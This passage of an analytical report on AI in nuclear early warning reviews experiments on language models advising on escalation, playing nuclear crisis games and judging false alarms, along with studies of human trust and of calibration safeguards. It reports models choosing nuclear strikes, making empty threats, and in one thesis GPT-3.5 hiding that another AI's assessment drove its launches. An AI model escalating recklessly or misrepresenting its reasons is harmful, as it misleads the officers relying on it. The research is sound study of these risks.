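All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. This is a little less alarming than it sounds, because a model that gave its usual answer 85 per cent of the time on every prompt would give that answer all five times on only about 44 per cent of them. Many of the disagreements were also between similar options, such as threatening and using conventional force.

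The last column of the table is more worrying. On average, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others on 24 per cent of escalation prompts. On 11 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and no escalation in others. Of DeepSeek's nuclear answers, 78 per cent were to prompts to which it gave a non-nuclear answer in another run.

The models had to return a short explanation and a choice, in a format with no place for a confidence figure. An officer who asked once would get one recommendation with a coherent argument for it, and no sign that the next run might produce the opposite recommendation. The free-form advice that models gave in Shrivastava and colleagues' study had the same drawback.

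If a model recommends a nuclear threat in two runs out of five and two officers consult it separately, they will get conflicting advice 48 per cent of the time. The model will advise both to make the threat 16 per cent of the time, and if they don't know that they used the same model, they may treat the second answer as independent support for the first.

Inconsistency can also reveal uncertainty that a model's wording hides. Shrivastava and colleagues cite work that detects hallucinations by asking a model the same question several times, on the reasoning that its answers vary more when it is less confident. Staff could test a model's advice the same way. But consistent advice can still be bad. Gemini was the most consistent model on the escalation prompts and also the one that most often recommended using nuclear weapons.

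### Whole crises, played by models against each other

Games played over many turns can show how a crisis develops, which single questions cannot. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

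On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. Each action had a number that the models could not see, such as 0 for returning to the starting positions, 450 for a first tactical nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out war. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

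| Model | Games in which it reached a tactical strike or higher | Games in which it reached a strategic nuclear threat or higher | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same figure for nuclear signalling, a milder step, and Payne's paper gives 95 per cent for both. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list.

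The 95 per cent for tactical strikes also covers threats against cities, because it includes every action numbered 450 or more. Payne mentions three occasions when a state threatened a strategic strike without the full effects of nuclear war. The figure is the share of games with at least one action at that level. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, calculates from Payne's charts that even the most aggressive model took such actions at most 11 per cent of the time. Both figures can be right, because an average game had about 31 actions. If each had a 10 per cent chance of reaching that level, 96 per cent of games would include at least one.

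The post's main criticism is of the simulated accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with one up to three steps higher, never with a milder one. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. By the post's count, there were 46 accidents in the 21 games. Two of the three all-out wars resulted from accidents that escalated a lesser action chosen by GPT-5.2. Payne states this plainly, but elsewhere in the paper he counts GPT-5.2 among the models willing to choose all-out war.

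These objections rule out using the tournament to estimate how often a model would recommend nuclear war, since a game that rewards escalation will produce it. Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial and says 21 games are too few for firm statistics. He responds to the charge that Cold War settings pushed the models into Cold War behaviour by saying that all three models had the same settings and behaved very differently.

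GPT-5.2 reached the level of a tactical strike in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. It lost all the open-ended games and won three-quarters of those with a time limit. This may be the most relevant result in the tournament, because nuclear warning always has a deadline. But the games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios, and Payne concedes that the two effects cannot be fully separated. Still, a developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have thought it very restrained.

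On average, Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's actual move by 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. An 85-point error matters little near the top of the scale, where most neighbouring actions are 100 or more points apart, but near the bottom 85 points separate a diplomatic protest from a full-scale invasion.

The worst errors were underestimates. In 11 per cent of its forecasts, GPT-5.2 underestimated the opponent's action by 200 points or more. In one game Gemini observed that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only another threat. GPT-5.2 then chose a final nuclear warning, which an accident turned into all-out war. In another game Claude took GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve just before GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won. In both cases the model mentioned the danger in its written analysis but left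 it out of its forecast, so a commander who received only the forecast would not know that the model had considered anything worse.

### One model in three experiments

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models in a board game where launching a nuclear weapon always wins. The opponent has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate, and the instructions don't mention civilians. In the version where the model's side is already winning easily, a launch is pointless. Touchent used a game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use.

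GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, so its results show how much depends on the set-up.

| Experiment | Situation | GPT-5.2's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advice to a real country, with five options | Recommended nuclear use in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers |
| Payne | Long crisis game with a rival nuclear power | Reached tactical-strike level in 64% of its games, but never chose all-out war |
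| Touchent | Board game in which a launch wins at no cost | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs |

The model was not necessarily being erratic, because launching is by design the best move in Touchent's game and a terrible one in most of Jensen and colleagues' scenarios. A headline figure for how often "AI" chooses nuclear weapons therefore depends mostly on the game.

Changes that should not affect the decision are more troubling. In the game it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to reason only in English, the rate rose to 93 per cent; with an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37 per cent. An engineer could add such an instruction to a military system, for example to make its reasoning easier to audit, with no reason to suspect that it affected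 nuclear advice. Five of the models launched in most runs whatever the language. Jensen and colleagues used only English prompts, so their figures may not hold in other languages.

Developers have already replaced most of the models in these studies. Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the versions they tested, and Payne expected his to go out of date quickly. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), he advised scepticism towards anyone who is very certain about what AI will never do. Newer models may well be more consistent, but the sensitivity to wording that Shrivastava and colleagues found in 2024 appeared again in 2026 in a different set of models.

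### Nobody has scored a model's reading of a warning

In all of these experiments, the model receives the facts of the crisis and decides what to do. No public study appears to test how accurately a current model can judge from ambiguous sensor data whether an attack is under way.

One of Payne's scenarios resembles a false alarm. Its prompt tells a leader that intelligence agencies report "with high confidence" that the other side is about to launch a massive nuclear strike, and that whoever strikes first will probably survive. Both leaders apparently get the same text, so each starts the game by reacting to an attack that the other has not decided on. Two of the tournament's three all-out wars happened in this scenario. But the prompt offers no evidence to weigh and strongly pushes the leader to strike, so the scenario can't show whether a model would have doubted the report.

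The closest thing to a test of judgement is an undergraduate thesis, which Tao summarises in *AI-nuclear integration*. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read 25 early-warning indicators in imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, estimated the chance of a North Korean launch and decided whether to strike first. In the last crisis the indicators did not look dangerous. Some runs also included an assessment that Tao had written to look like another AI system's, which put the chance of attack at 67 per cent and recommended a strike. The supposed system had seemed reliable in the earlier crises.

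Without the assessment, neither model launched in any of its ten runs. With it, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs out of ten and GPT-4 in four. The GPT-3.5 result is too large to be chance, but a gap as wide as GPT-4's would arise about 9 per cent of the time even if the assessment had no effect. Both models are now very old, and Tao tried only one wording of the instructions.

GPT-3.5's explanations may matter more than its launches. It launched only in runs that included another AI system's assessment, but in five of its nine launches it did not mention that assessment and wrote that the warning data themselves looked dangerous. An officer reading this would think the indicators supported a strike. In a warning centre, a language model that summarised a classifier's output in this way would make one source look like two. Tao recommends running AI systems in parallel and never feeding one system's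 output into another.

Jensen and colleagues did not mark answers right or wrong, because even experts disagree sharply about nuclear policy. They suggest giving experts the same scenarios for comparison. That is reasonable for questions about what a country should do, but testers can mark answers about whether missiles are in the air, because in a simulation they know whether there are any.

A scored test might resemble one from weather forecasting. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) replayed real alerts from the US National Weather Service to an AI assistant. Without the alert data, the assistant described conditions as calm during an official alert in 38 per cent of cases under a neutral prompt. With the data, it never did so in 135 responses, but one version that had the data raised alarms on quiet days. An automatic keyword check caught only 4 of the 57 false reassurances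 that human readers found, so a nuclear version of the test would also need people to mark the answers.

The weather study also found a fault similar to the one behind NORAD's false alarm of November 1979. Software that ignored an alert's status field would show users a test warning as a real one. The researchers noticed this in their own system only because the model happened to mention that the alert was a test.

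## Experiments on people who receive a machine's warning

If a decision-support system leaves the decision to people, a wrong warning does harm only when somebody acts on it. People can misjudge a machine through automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output more than its accuracy warrants, or algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject its output even when it is the better guide.

Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they do nothing because the machine raised no alert. In missile warning, officers making the first error would accept a false alarm, and those making the second would overlook an attack the machine had missed. Algorithm aversion could also cause either mistake, because officers might dismiss a correct warning or a correct report that nothing was coming.

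### Petrov's position, with an AI system added

The experiment closest to a nuclear false alarm comes from the undergraduate thesis that also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It put 113 people in a position like Petrov's, with an AI system reporting a probable attack while the warning data showed little sign of one.

The participants faced the same five imaginary crises with North Korea as the models did, and had a minute and 45 seconds to read the 25 indicators in each and make a decision. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched, and the fifth was the test.

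One group saw only the indicators. The other two also read an assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, although the author controlled its content. In the first four crises, one of these two groups read only sensible assessments, while one of the four that the other group read gave an absurdly high risk for a crisis that looked safe. In the fifth crisis, both groups read the same false assessment as the models, which gave a 67 per cent chance of attack and advised striking first.

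| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI assessment | 8.8% (3 of 34) |
| AI that had been sensible four times | 31.4% (11 of 35) |
| AI that had failed once in four | 9.1% (4 of 44) |

The head counts were calculated from the percentages and the total of 113. If the AI assessment had made no difference, a gap as wide as that between the first two groups would appear about 3 per cent of the time. The effect is probably real, but because the groups are small, the true increase could be anywhere from about 5 to 40 percentage points.

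The people who launched were not necessarily foolish. The AI assessment added no new evidence, because it rested on the same 25 indicators they could read themselves. But they had only about four seconds for each indicator, and someone who had not finished reading might reasonably rely on a system that had done well so far. Still, four correct assessments are weak evidence that a system is reliable, since one that was wrong half the time would get four in a row right once in 16 attempts on average.

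The practice crises may also have given participants the wrong base rate for attacks. If even one of the four ended with a North Korean launch, participants had reason to think that a quarter of such crises end in an attack. No real crisis has ever ended in a nuclear attack on the United States.

Participants tended to launch once they put the chance of an attack above about 61 per cent, so anyone who simply adopted the AI's estimate of 67 per cent would have launched. Under the decision rule for launching on a warning, a 61 per cent threshold means treating a mistaken launch as only about one and a half times as bad as failing to launch during a real attack.

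In the thesis's second experiment, the two language models took the same survey and estimated a higher risk than people did in three of the five crises. GPT-3.5 also tended to launch at a lower estimated risk than people did, at about 54 per cent. Used as an adviser, such a model would start recommending a strike before most of these participants would have chosen one.

The thesis had no group that received the same advice from a human analyst. Participants might have followed a confident analyst just as readily, so the experiment may have measured trust in advice generally rather than trust in machines. The participants were also unlike warning-centre staff, since 68 per cent reported no significant relevant expertise.

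The most hopeful result is in the third row of the table. Seeing the AI fail once during practice brought launches back to the level of the group with no AI, which suggests that crews should see their software fail in training. However, the practice failure was of the same kind as the one in the test, an alarming assessment of a crisis that looked safe. Crews would also need to recognise failures that their instructors had not thought of.

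The experiment also included only one crisis, in which the AI was wrong, so it did not test whether people who had seen the AI fail would also have ignored a correct warning. This is plausible, because *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites earlier work in which people distrusted a system after a failure even if it was normally very reliable.

### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

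Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's experiment included a human adviser, which the thesis lacked. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail.

After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of ten or seven seconds. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the recommendation came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right or wrong.

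Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice, and they showed no general preference for machines. They switched most often for the human when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and more often for the AI when the adviser was described as still in testing. Claims of extensive testing raised the switching rate by less than two percentage points.

A high switching rate does not by itself show automation bias, because taking advice is sensible for someone who is guessing. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers 18 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

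Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They combined quiz answers, familiarity and experience into one index. People with the lowest scores switched their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, those in the middle about 25 per cent, and those with the highest scores about 16 per cent. They attribute this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners who have learned a little become overconfident. If they are right, a short introductory course on AI meant to make a warning crew careful could make it more trusting.

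That conclusion needs some caution because the right-hand end of the curve is based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index whose highest score was 0.86, and only 25 of some 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly. Horowitz and Kahn's main statistical model also accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in switching, so although knowledge of AI may matter, nearly all of the variation came from other factors.

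### West Point cadets

Members of the public do not staff warning centres, so for *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 52% | 77% |
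| Answers changed after advice, in the paper's tables | 23% | 14% |
| Answers changed after advice, in the paper's text | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

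The paper gives two sets of switching rates and does not reconcile them. In both, the cadets switched a little more than half as often as the public. The measures of automation bias also agree, with cadets following wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

Kahn and colleagues also conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias, and equally common in both groups. The figures probably don't support this. The researchers counted correct advice as rejected whenever the person did not switch to it. Their comparison covers 1,592 rounds, close to the total expected if it included every easier round with AI advice (702 people with five rounds each, and AI advice in 45 per cent of them, makes about 1,580). Many of the supposed rejections must then have come from people whose first answer already agreed with the advice. The paper's real-life example of aversion,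 the *Vincennes*, is also doubtful, since that crew seem to have misread their computer more than they distrusted it.

The cadets paid more attention than the public to how much the adviser had been tested. They switched 8.5 per cent of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent for one still in testing, while the public switched 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made almost no difference to the cadets. Kahn and colleagues see this as the justified confidence that the academy tries to teach.

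The cadets' trust in the label was not justified in the experiment, because the researchers had chosen right and wrong advice at random, whatever the label. The cadets could not have known that, and in ordinary life trusting the better-tested system is a good rule. But the rule makes them dependent on the label. Missile-warning software could truthfully be labelled "extensively tested" after thousands of simulated attacks that looked nothing like a real one.

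It is unclear why the cadets did better. West Point teaches every cadet something about AI and decisions in combat, but it also selects its students, and these cadets were much better at the task to begin with. They took the survey three years after the public did, and ChatGPT had come out in between. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, for a tiny amount of course credit. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in it, age and sex, so skill at the task does not seem to explain all of it. They say they cannot prove that training was the cause.

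The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants in rounds without advice gave an answer and moved on, with no second chance to notice anything. It therefore did not test whether people would overlook an attack that the machine had missed, the mistake that would let a surprise attack succeed.

### Why a more accurate machine can be harder to doubt

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

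The likely reason is that checking takes effort and seldom turns up a mistake when the system is reliable. Officers who check an unreliable system often find mistakes, which encourages more checking and keeps them in practice. With an excellent system, they may find nothing for months, and each fruitless check makes the next seem less worthwhile. Checking less is a fairly sensible use of attention except when the system is wrong.

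The important measure is how many errors get past both the machine and the person. Suppose one system is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases, and its crew, used to its mistakes, catches eight of them. Another is wrong in only two of every 100 cases, but its crew has stopped checking and catches neither. Two errors get through either way, even though the second machine makes a fifth as many. If the second machine were wrong only once in 100 cases, just one error would get through, even with no checking. A more accurate machine can therefore be worth having even if it makes people complacent, but the improvement will be smaller than the machine's own test results suggest.

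Complacency is worse when the remaining errors are unusual. Engineers remove the mistakes they can foresee, and people are there largely to catch the rest. If the software has handled every ordinary case well for years, it may be that nobody on the shift has ever had to overrule it.

The system correctly reports no attack on nearly every day, which encourages warning crews to trust it when it reports nothing. But most of the missile tracks that software flags are false, so crews also learn to distrust its alarms. Filtering software would remove the obvious false tracks, making alarms rarer and seemingly more serious. A president has hardly any experience with the system and would have to rely on whatever confidence the briefing officer expressed.

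### What senior officers say they would trust

The officers who advise a president are much older than cadets. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment from October 2023 that surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. In a conjoint experiment, people rate invented products whose features vary at random, and the researcher calculates how much each feature affects the rating.

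The officers read about a large war in which the US Army adopted a new AI technology. Nine features varied, including the technology's purpose and precision, how much control people kept, and how many civilians died. The officers rated their trust from strong distrust to strong trust, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Feature | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
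| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Control shared between people and machine | 0.68 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Used for intelligence collection | 0.68 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

These officers trusted AI less when it acted alone, and even less when it acted alone in strikes. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Yet the average rating for a fully autonomous technology was still slightly above the middle of the scale, and a rating fell below the middle only when civilian deaths were heavy.

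The result for intelligence collection may matter most for nuclear warning. Officers were more willing to trust AI for collecting intelligence than for strikes, presumably because gathering information seems harmless. But missile warning is also a form of information gathering, and its output could lead to a nuclear strike. Officers who would never let a machine choose a target might still readily trust a machine's warning of an attack.

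Accuracy is also a doubtful guide, because a system looking for something as rare as a nuclear attack could easily be more than 95 per cent accurate while nearly all of its alarms were false. One officer wanted that level of accuracy before trusting a strike system that had no human to hold accountable.

Lushenko measured officers' attitudes, not their behaviour. The officers never saw a warning or had to act on one, and, as he acknowledges, the survey did not recreate the stress of a crisis. He considers the results relevant to strategic decisions because the same people connect tactics to strategy, but the scenario was about a battlefield technology. The survey does not rule out that people who describe themselves as sceptical might still follow a machine when they have a minute to decide.

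### Playing the president

The Nuclear Biscuit is the experiment that comes closest to the pressure of a real decision. It is a virtual-reality simulation by the political scientist Sharon Weiner and the physicist Moritz Kütt, named after the card with the codes a president uses to authenticate a launch order. Participants take the oath as president and then learn that missiles are heading for the United States. They have only minutes to choose a response before the attack destroys America's land-based missiles.

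From September to December 2021, Weiner and Kütt collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which helped produce the simulation.

According to Riles in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, the notes to a podcast interview with Weiner, two-thirds of participants launched "even when warned of uncertainty or potential false alarms".

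No published paper seems to confirm that figure. For *Nuclear Biscuit*, Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews in a public archive, for release in December 2025, but the archive's description does not give the number of launches. A seminar abstract from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security mentions one experiment and two controlled observations, and it is unclear whether the two-thirds figure covers all three.

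Even an exact figure would be hard to interpret as a measure of trust in a warning. Someone might launch because they believed the missiles were real, because they thought retaliation was a president's duty, or because they wanted to see what the simulation was like. To separate these motives, Weiner and Kütt would need to compare groups that received the same briefing with different chances of a false alarm. A launch rate that stayed the same when the warning became much less reliable would be more worrying than any single percentage.

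Later work by Weiner suggests that part of the launch rate comes from how advisers present the choices. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a survey experiment in which more people declined to launch when "don't launch" appeared on the list of options. Without it, some people picked the strike with the fewest casualties, and it apparently did not occur to them that they could refuse all the options.

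The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues found that the other options on a list affect whether people choose a nuclear strike. Some people who chose not to strike when offered only one nuclear strike changed their minds when the researchers added a second, which made one of the two strikes look less terrible. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, recommend printing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page, and in the same format, as the strike options.

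This matters for the design of decision-support screens. A program could give an accurate probability of attack and still make a president more likely to launch by listing three strike options below it.

### Which way a trained crew would err

Participants in these experiments used the machine for no more than about ten decisions, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. The thesis says real officers might be less easily swayed, because people work harder when the stakes are high and senior decision makers may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. It also gives reasons why they might be more easily swayed. Stress and time pressure make people rely on machines, real software might weigh thousands of indicators instead of 25, and months of good performance would build far more trust than four practice rounds.

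The thesis's launch rate of 31 per cent is not good evidence for models of accidental war, because it comes from a small survey about striking North Korea first. It is close to the average of one in three that Barrett and colleagues used for the chance that a leader would launch on a false alarm, but the agreement is a coincidence, since they had almost no data on which to base their figure.

Participants in all of the experiments had no way to check the warning. In November 1979, officers looked at the raw satellite data and telephoned the radar sites, but a person taking a survey has only what is on the screen. The experiments therefore probably overstate the danger of alarms that leave time for a phone call. They are more realistic for alarms from software with no site to call.

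Participants in the surveys also decided alone, whereas a warning passes through a chain of people. If each of two officers had a 31 per cent chance of accepting a false warning, and they judged independently, both would accept it only about 10 per cent of the time. But the second officer usually knows what the first one concluded, and may take it as confirmation. A single sceptic can stop a false alarm, but an officer who confidently believes it can make it look better established than it is. The laboratory experiments with teams that Kahn and colleagues suggest would show which effect is stronger.

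A better experiment would use serving warning officers on long simulated shifts, with software that was nearly always right. It would include both a false alarm and a missed attack, a comparison group that received human advice, and a telephone. It would be expensive because each officer can be surprised only once. The thesis suggests that a single failure changes how people treat the system, so any later results would come from officers who were already warier. To have a good chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the thesis, researchers would need about 50 officers in each group, and considerably more if training had reduced the effect.

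## Technical safeguards and how far they have been tested

Training crews to doubt a warning achieves less if the software always presents its output as certain. Engineers can also change the software by correcting its confidence, letting it decline to answer or adding checks around it. Researchers published tests of most of these safeguards in 2025 and 2026. One test used military radar images, but the others used material such as trivia questions, photographs and sales records. The tests are therefore better evidence of how each safeguard fails than of how often it would fail in a warning centre.

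### Correcting the confidence score

The easiest repair is to rescale the classifier's scores without changing the classifier itself. In temperature scaling, engineers convert each score to odds and raise the odds to the power 1/*T*, choosing *T* so that the new scores match the classifier's record on examples with known labels. In the earlier invented test, the classifier was right 93 per cent of the time when its score was 98 per cent, which is odds of 49 to 1. With *T* = 1.5, the odds become about 13 to 1, or 93 per cent.

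Temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores. If a sunlit cloud scores 0.99 and a real missile 0.95, the cloud will still outrank the missile whatever the temperature *T* is. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) points out that if the scores give no sign of which answers are wrong, temperature scaling cannot add one.

The right value of *T* also depends on the data. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that temperature scaling removed only part of a language model's overconfidence on data unlike the training set. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) ran 1,176 trials in which they fitted a correction on one type of task and used it on another. The models, most of them small, had to judge whether an answer was correct. A standard correction fitted on the old task had a "harm rate" of 0.34, presumably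 the share of cases in which it made the scores worse. A correction fitted on 16 labelled examples from the new task had a rate of 0.09.

Sixteen examples would be easy to collect for a new satellite or an unfamiliar rocket, but there are none for a nuclear attack, and during an alarm nobody learns the correct label until the missiles land or fail to arrive. Afrin and Shihab also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibration on new data if it has labels only for the old data. Rescaling is worth doing for routine events, but it can't justify trusting a 95 per cent score in a crisis.

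### Letting the system decline

Abstention means a system declines to answer, or passes the case to a person, when it is unsure. This requires a good way to detect when the system is likely to be wrong, and language models are poor at following instructions to answer only above a stated level of confidence. One remedy is to train a separate program to check the answers.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) added a checker, which they call a selector, to a mid-sized open model. The selector estimated the chance that a proposed answer to a question was right, and the system released the answer only if that chance was above a threshold. On one set of trivia questions, the system answered 30.9 per cent of questions with the selector, compared with 20.2 per cent with a filter based on the model's own rescaled confidence. Of the answers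 released, 14.5 per cent were wrong with the selector and 23.0 per cent with the filter. Per 100 questions, that is about 26 right answers with the selector and 16 with the filter, with between four and five wrong answers in each case.

On a second set of trivia questions, which the researchers had not used to fit the selector, it still scored higher than the filter. But the penalty for wrong answers was so large that a program that never answered would have outscored both.

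Commercial models have become much better at declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a hallucination rate of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The lowest rate in the AI Index was 22 per cent, on an easier edition of the same test. Strong models still differ considerably in caution. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68 per cent of the questions right, the highest share, but its net score implies that it got about 22 per cent wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59 per cent right and only 5 per cent wrong.

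A model that often declines to answer does not necessarily decline at the right times. To separate the two, *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each in two versions. One version included the right answer. The other replaced it with a fourth wrong answer, so the only correct choice was the option to abstain.

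| Model | Abstained when the right answer was listed | Abstained when it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by just five percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable. Astra's caution had some value, since 54 per cent of its answers were right, compared with 26 to 38 per cent for the other models. AI models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic expert reviewed them, so some of the "wrong" options may be defensible.

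This test resembles the hardest case for a warning classifier, which is a harmless event that fits none of its categories. Most of these models would usually have assigned it to one anyway.

Even when a system abstains at the right time, people have to assess the events it leaves undecided. If filtering software passed 5 per cent of the Space Force's 6,500 potential missile events a month to crews, they would get about 11 a day, which seems manageable. But if a system abstained during an apparent attack, officers would have a few minutes and no assessment from it, so they would need practice at working without one.

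### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. It works with any classifier, even a badly calibrated one.

Suppose a classifier labels infrared events "missile" or "harmless", and engineers want sets that contain the true label 80 per cent of the time. They run it on nine recorded events that it did not see in training and note the share it gives to the correct label each time. From highest to lowest, the shares are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.85, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. With *n* recorded events and an allowed error rate α, the cutoff is the share in this position:

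⌈(*n* + 1) × (1 − α)⌉ = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8

The half-brackets mean rounding up. The eighth share is 0.30, so from now on the set includes every label with a share of at least 0.30.

| New event | Share for "missile" | Share for "harmless" | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, steady plume | 0.97 | 0.03 | Missile |
| Brief flash near a cloud | 0.55 | 0.45 | Missile or harmless |
| Slow, faint glow | 0.20 | 0.80 | Harmless |

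The guarantee holds because, if a tenth event comes from the same source as the other nine, the share for its correct label is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the top eight, in which case the set includes the correct label. A stricter guarantee needs more recordings, at least 99 for an error rate of 1 per cent and 999 for 0.1 per cent.

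An operator who sees "missile or harmless" knows that the classifier can't distinguish the two, which a score of 0.55 might not convey. But a result of "missile" alone does not mean there is an 80 per cent chance of a missile, because the guarantee is an average over all events and missiles are rare. A program that always answered "harmless" could meet the guarantee and still miss every missile. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) includes a similar warning that average coverage does not ensure coverage for a subgroup.

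Engineers can fix this by setting a separate cutoff for each label, using only recordings of that type of event. If the error rate for harmless events were set at 1 per cent, then on average at most 1 per cent of them would get a set containing only "missile". With 6,500 events a month, almost all harmless, that still allows up to 65 false alarms a month on average.

More seriously, the guarantee holds only if new data resemble the old. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, tested the method on eight tasks in a company's supply chain, such as predicting payment terms. Lee trained the classifiers on records from before February 2020, set the cutoffs using records from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and tested on later ones. The target was 90 per cent coverage.

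Coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer, fell from 84–93 per cent to 12–22 per cent on three tasks and stayed at 99.9 per cent on a fourth. In the worst cases the classifier became more confident as it became less accurate, so its sets shrank even as they left out the right answer more often. These tasks had between 45 and 459 possible labels, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about a classifier with two. A method that kept adjusting the cutoff restored much of the coverage, but often only by making the sets too large to be useful. It also needs a steady supply of correct labels, which would not be available during an attack.

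### Detecting unfamiliar input

A warning system would be safer if it could recognise data unlike its training examples and tell the operator. A common detector compares the classifier's internal representation of a new input, a long list of numbers, with those of the training examples. It flags the input if even the nearest example is unusually far away. Engineers might set the limit so that the detector flags 1 per cent of familiar data.

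The test closest to missile warning comes from US Navy and Air Force laboratories. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained classifiers on simulated radar images of ten kinds of military target, with heavy random noise added. They tested four of the classifiers, with a detector of this kind, on several other image sets.

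| Test images | Share the detector flagged | Share the classifier got right |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from a similar angle | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of household objects, and pure noise | 100% | No correct label exists |

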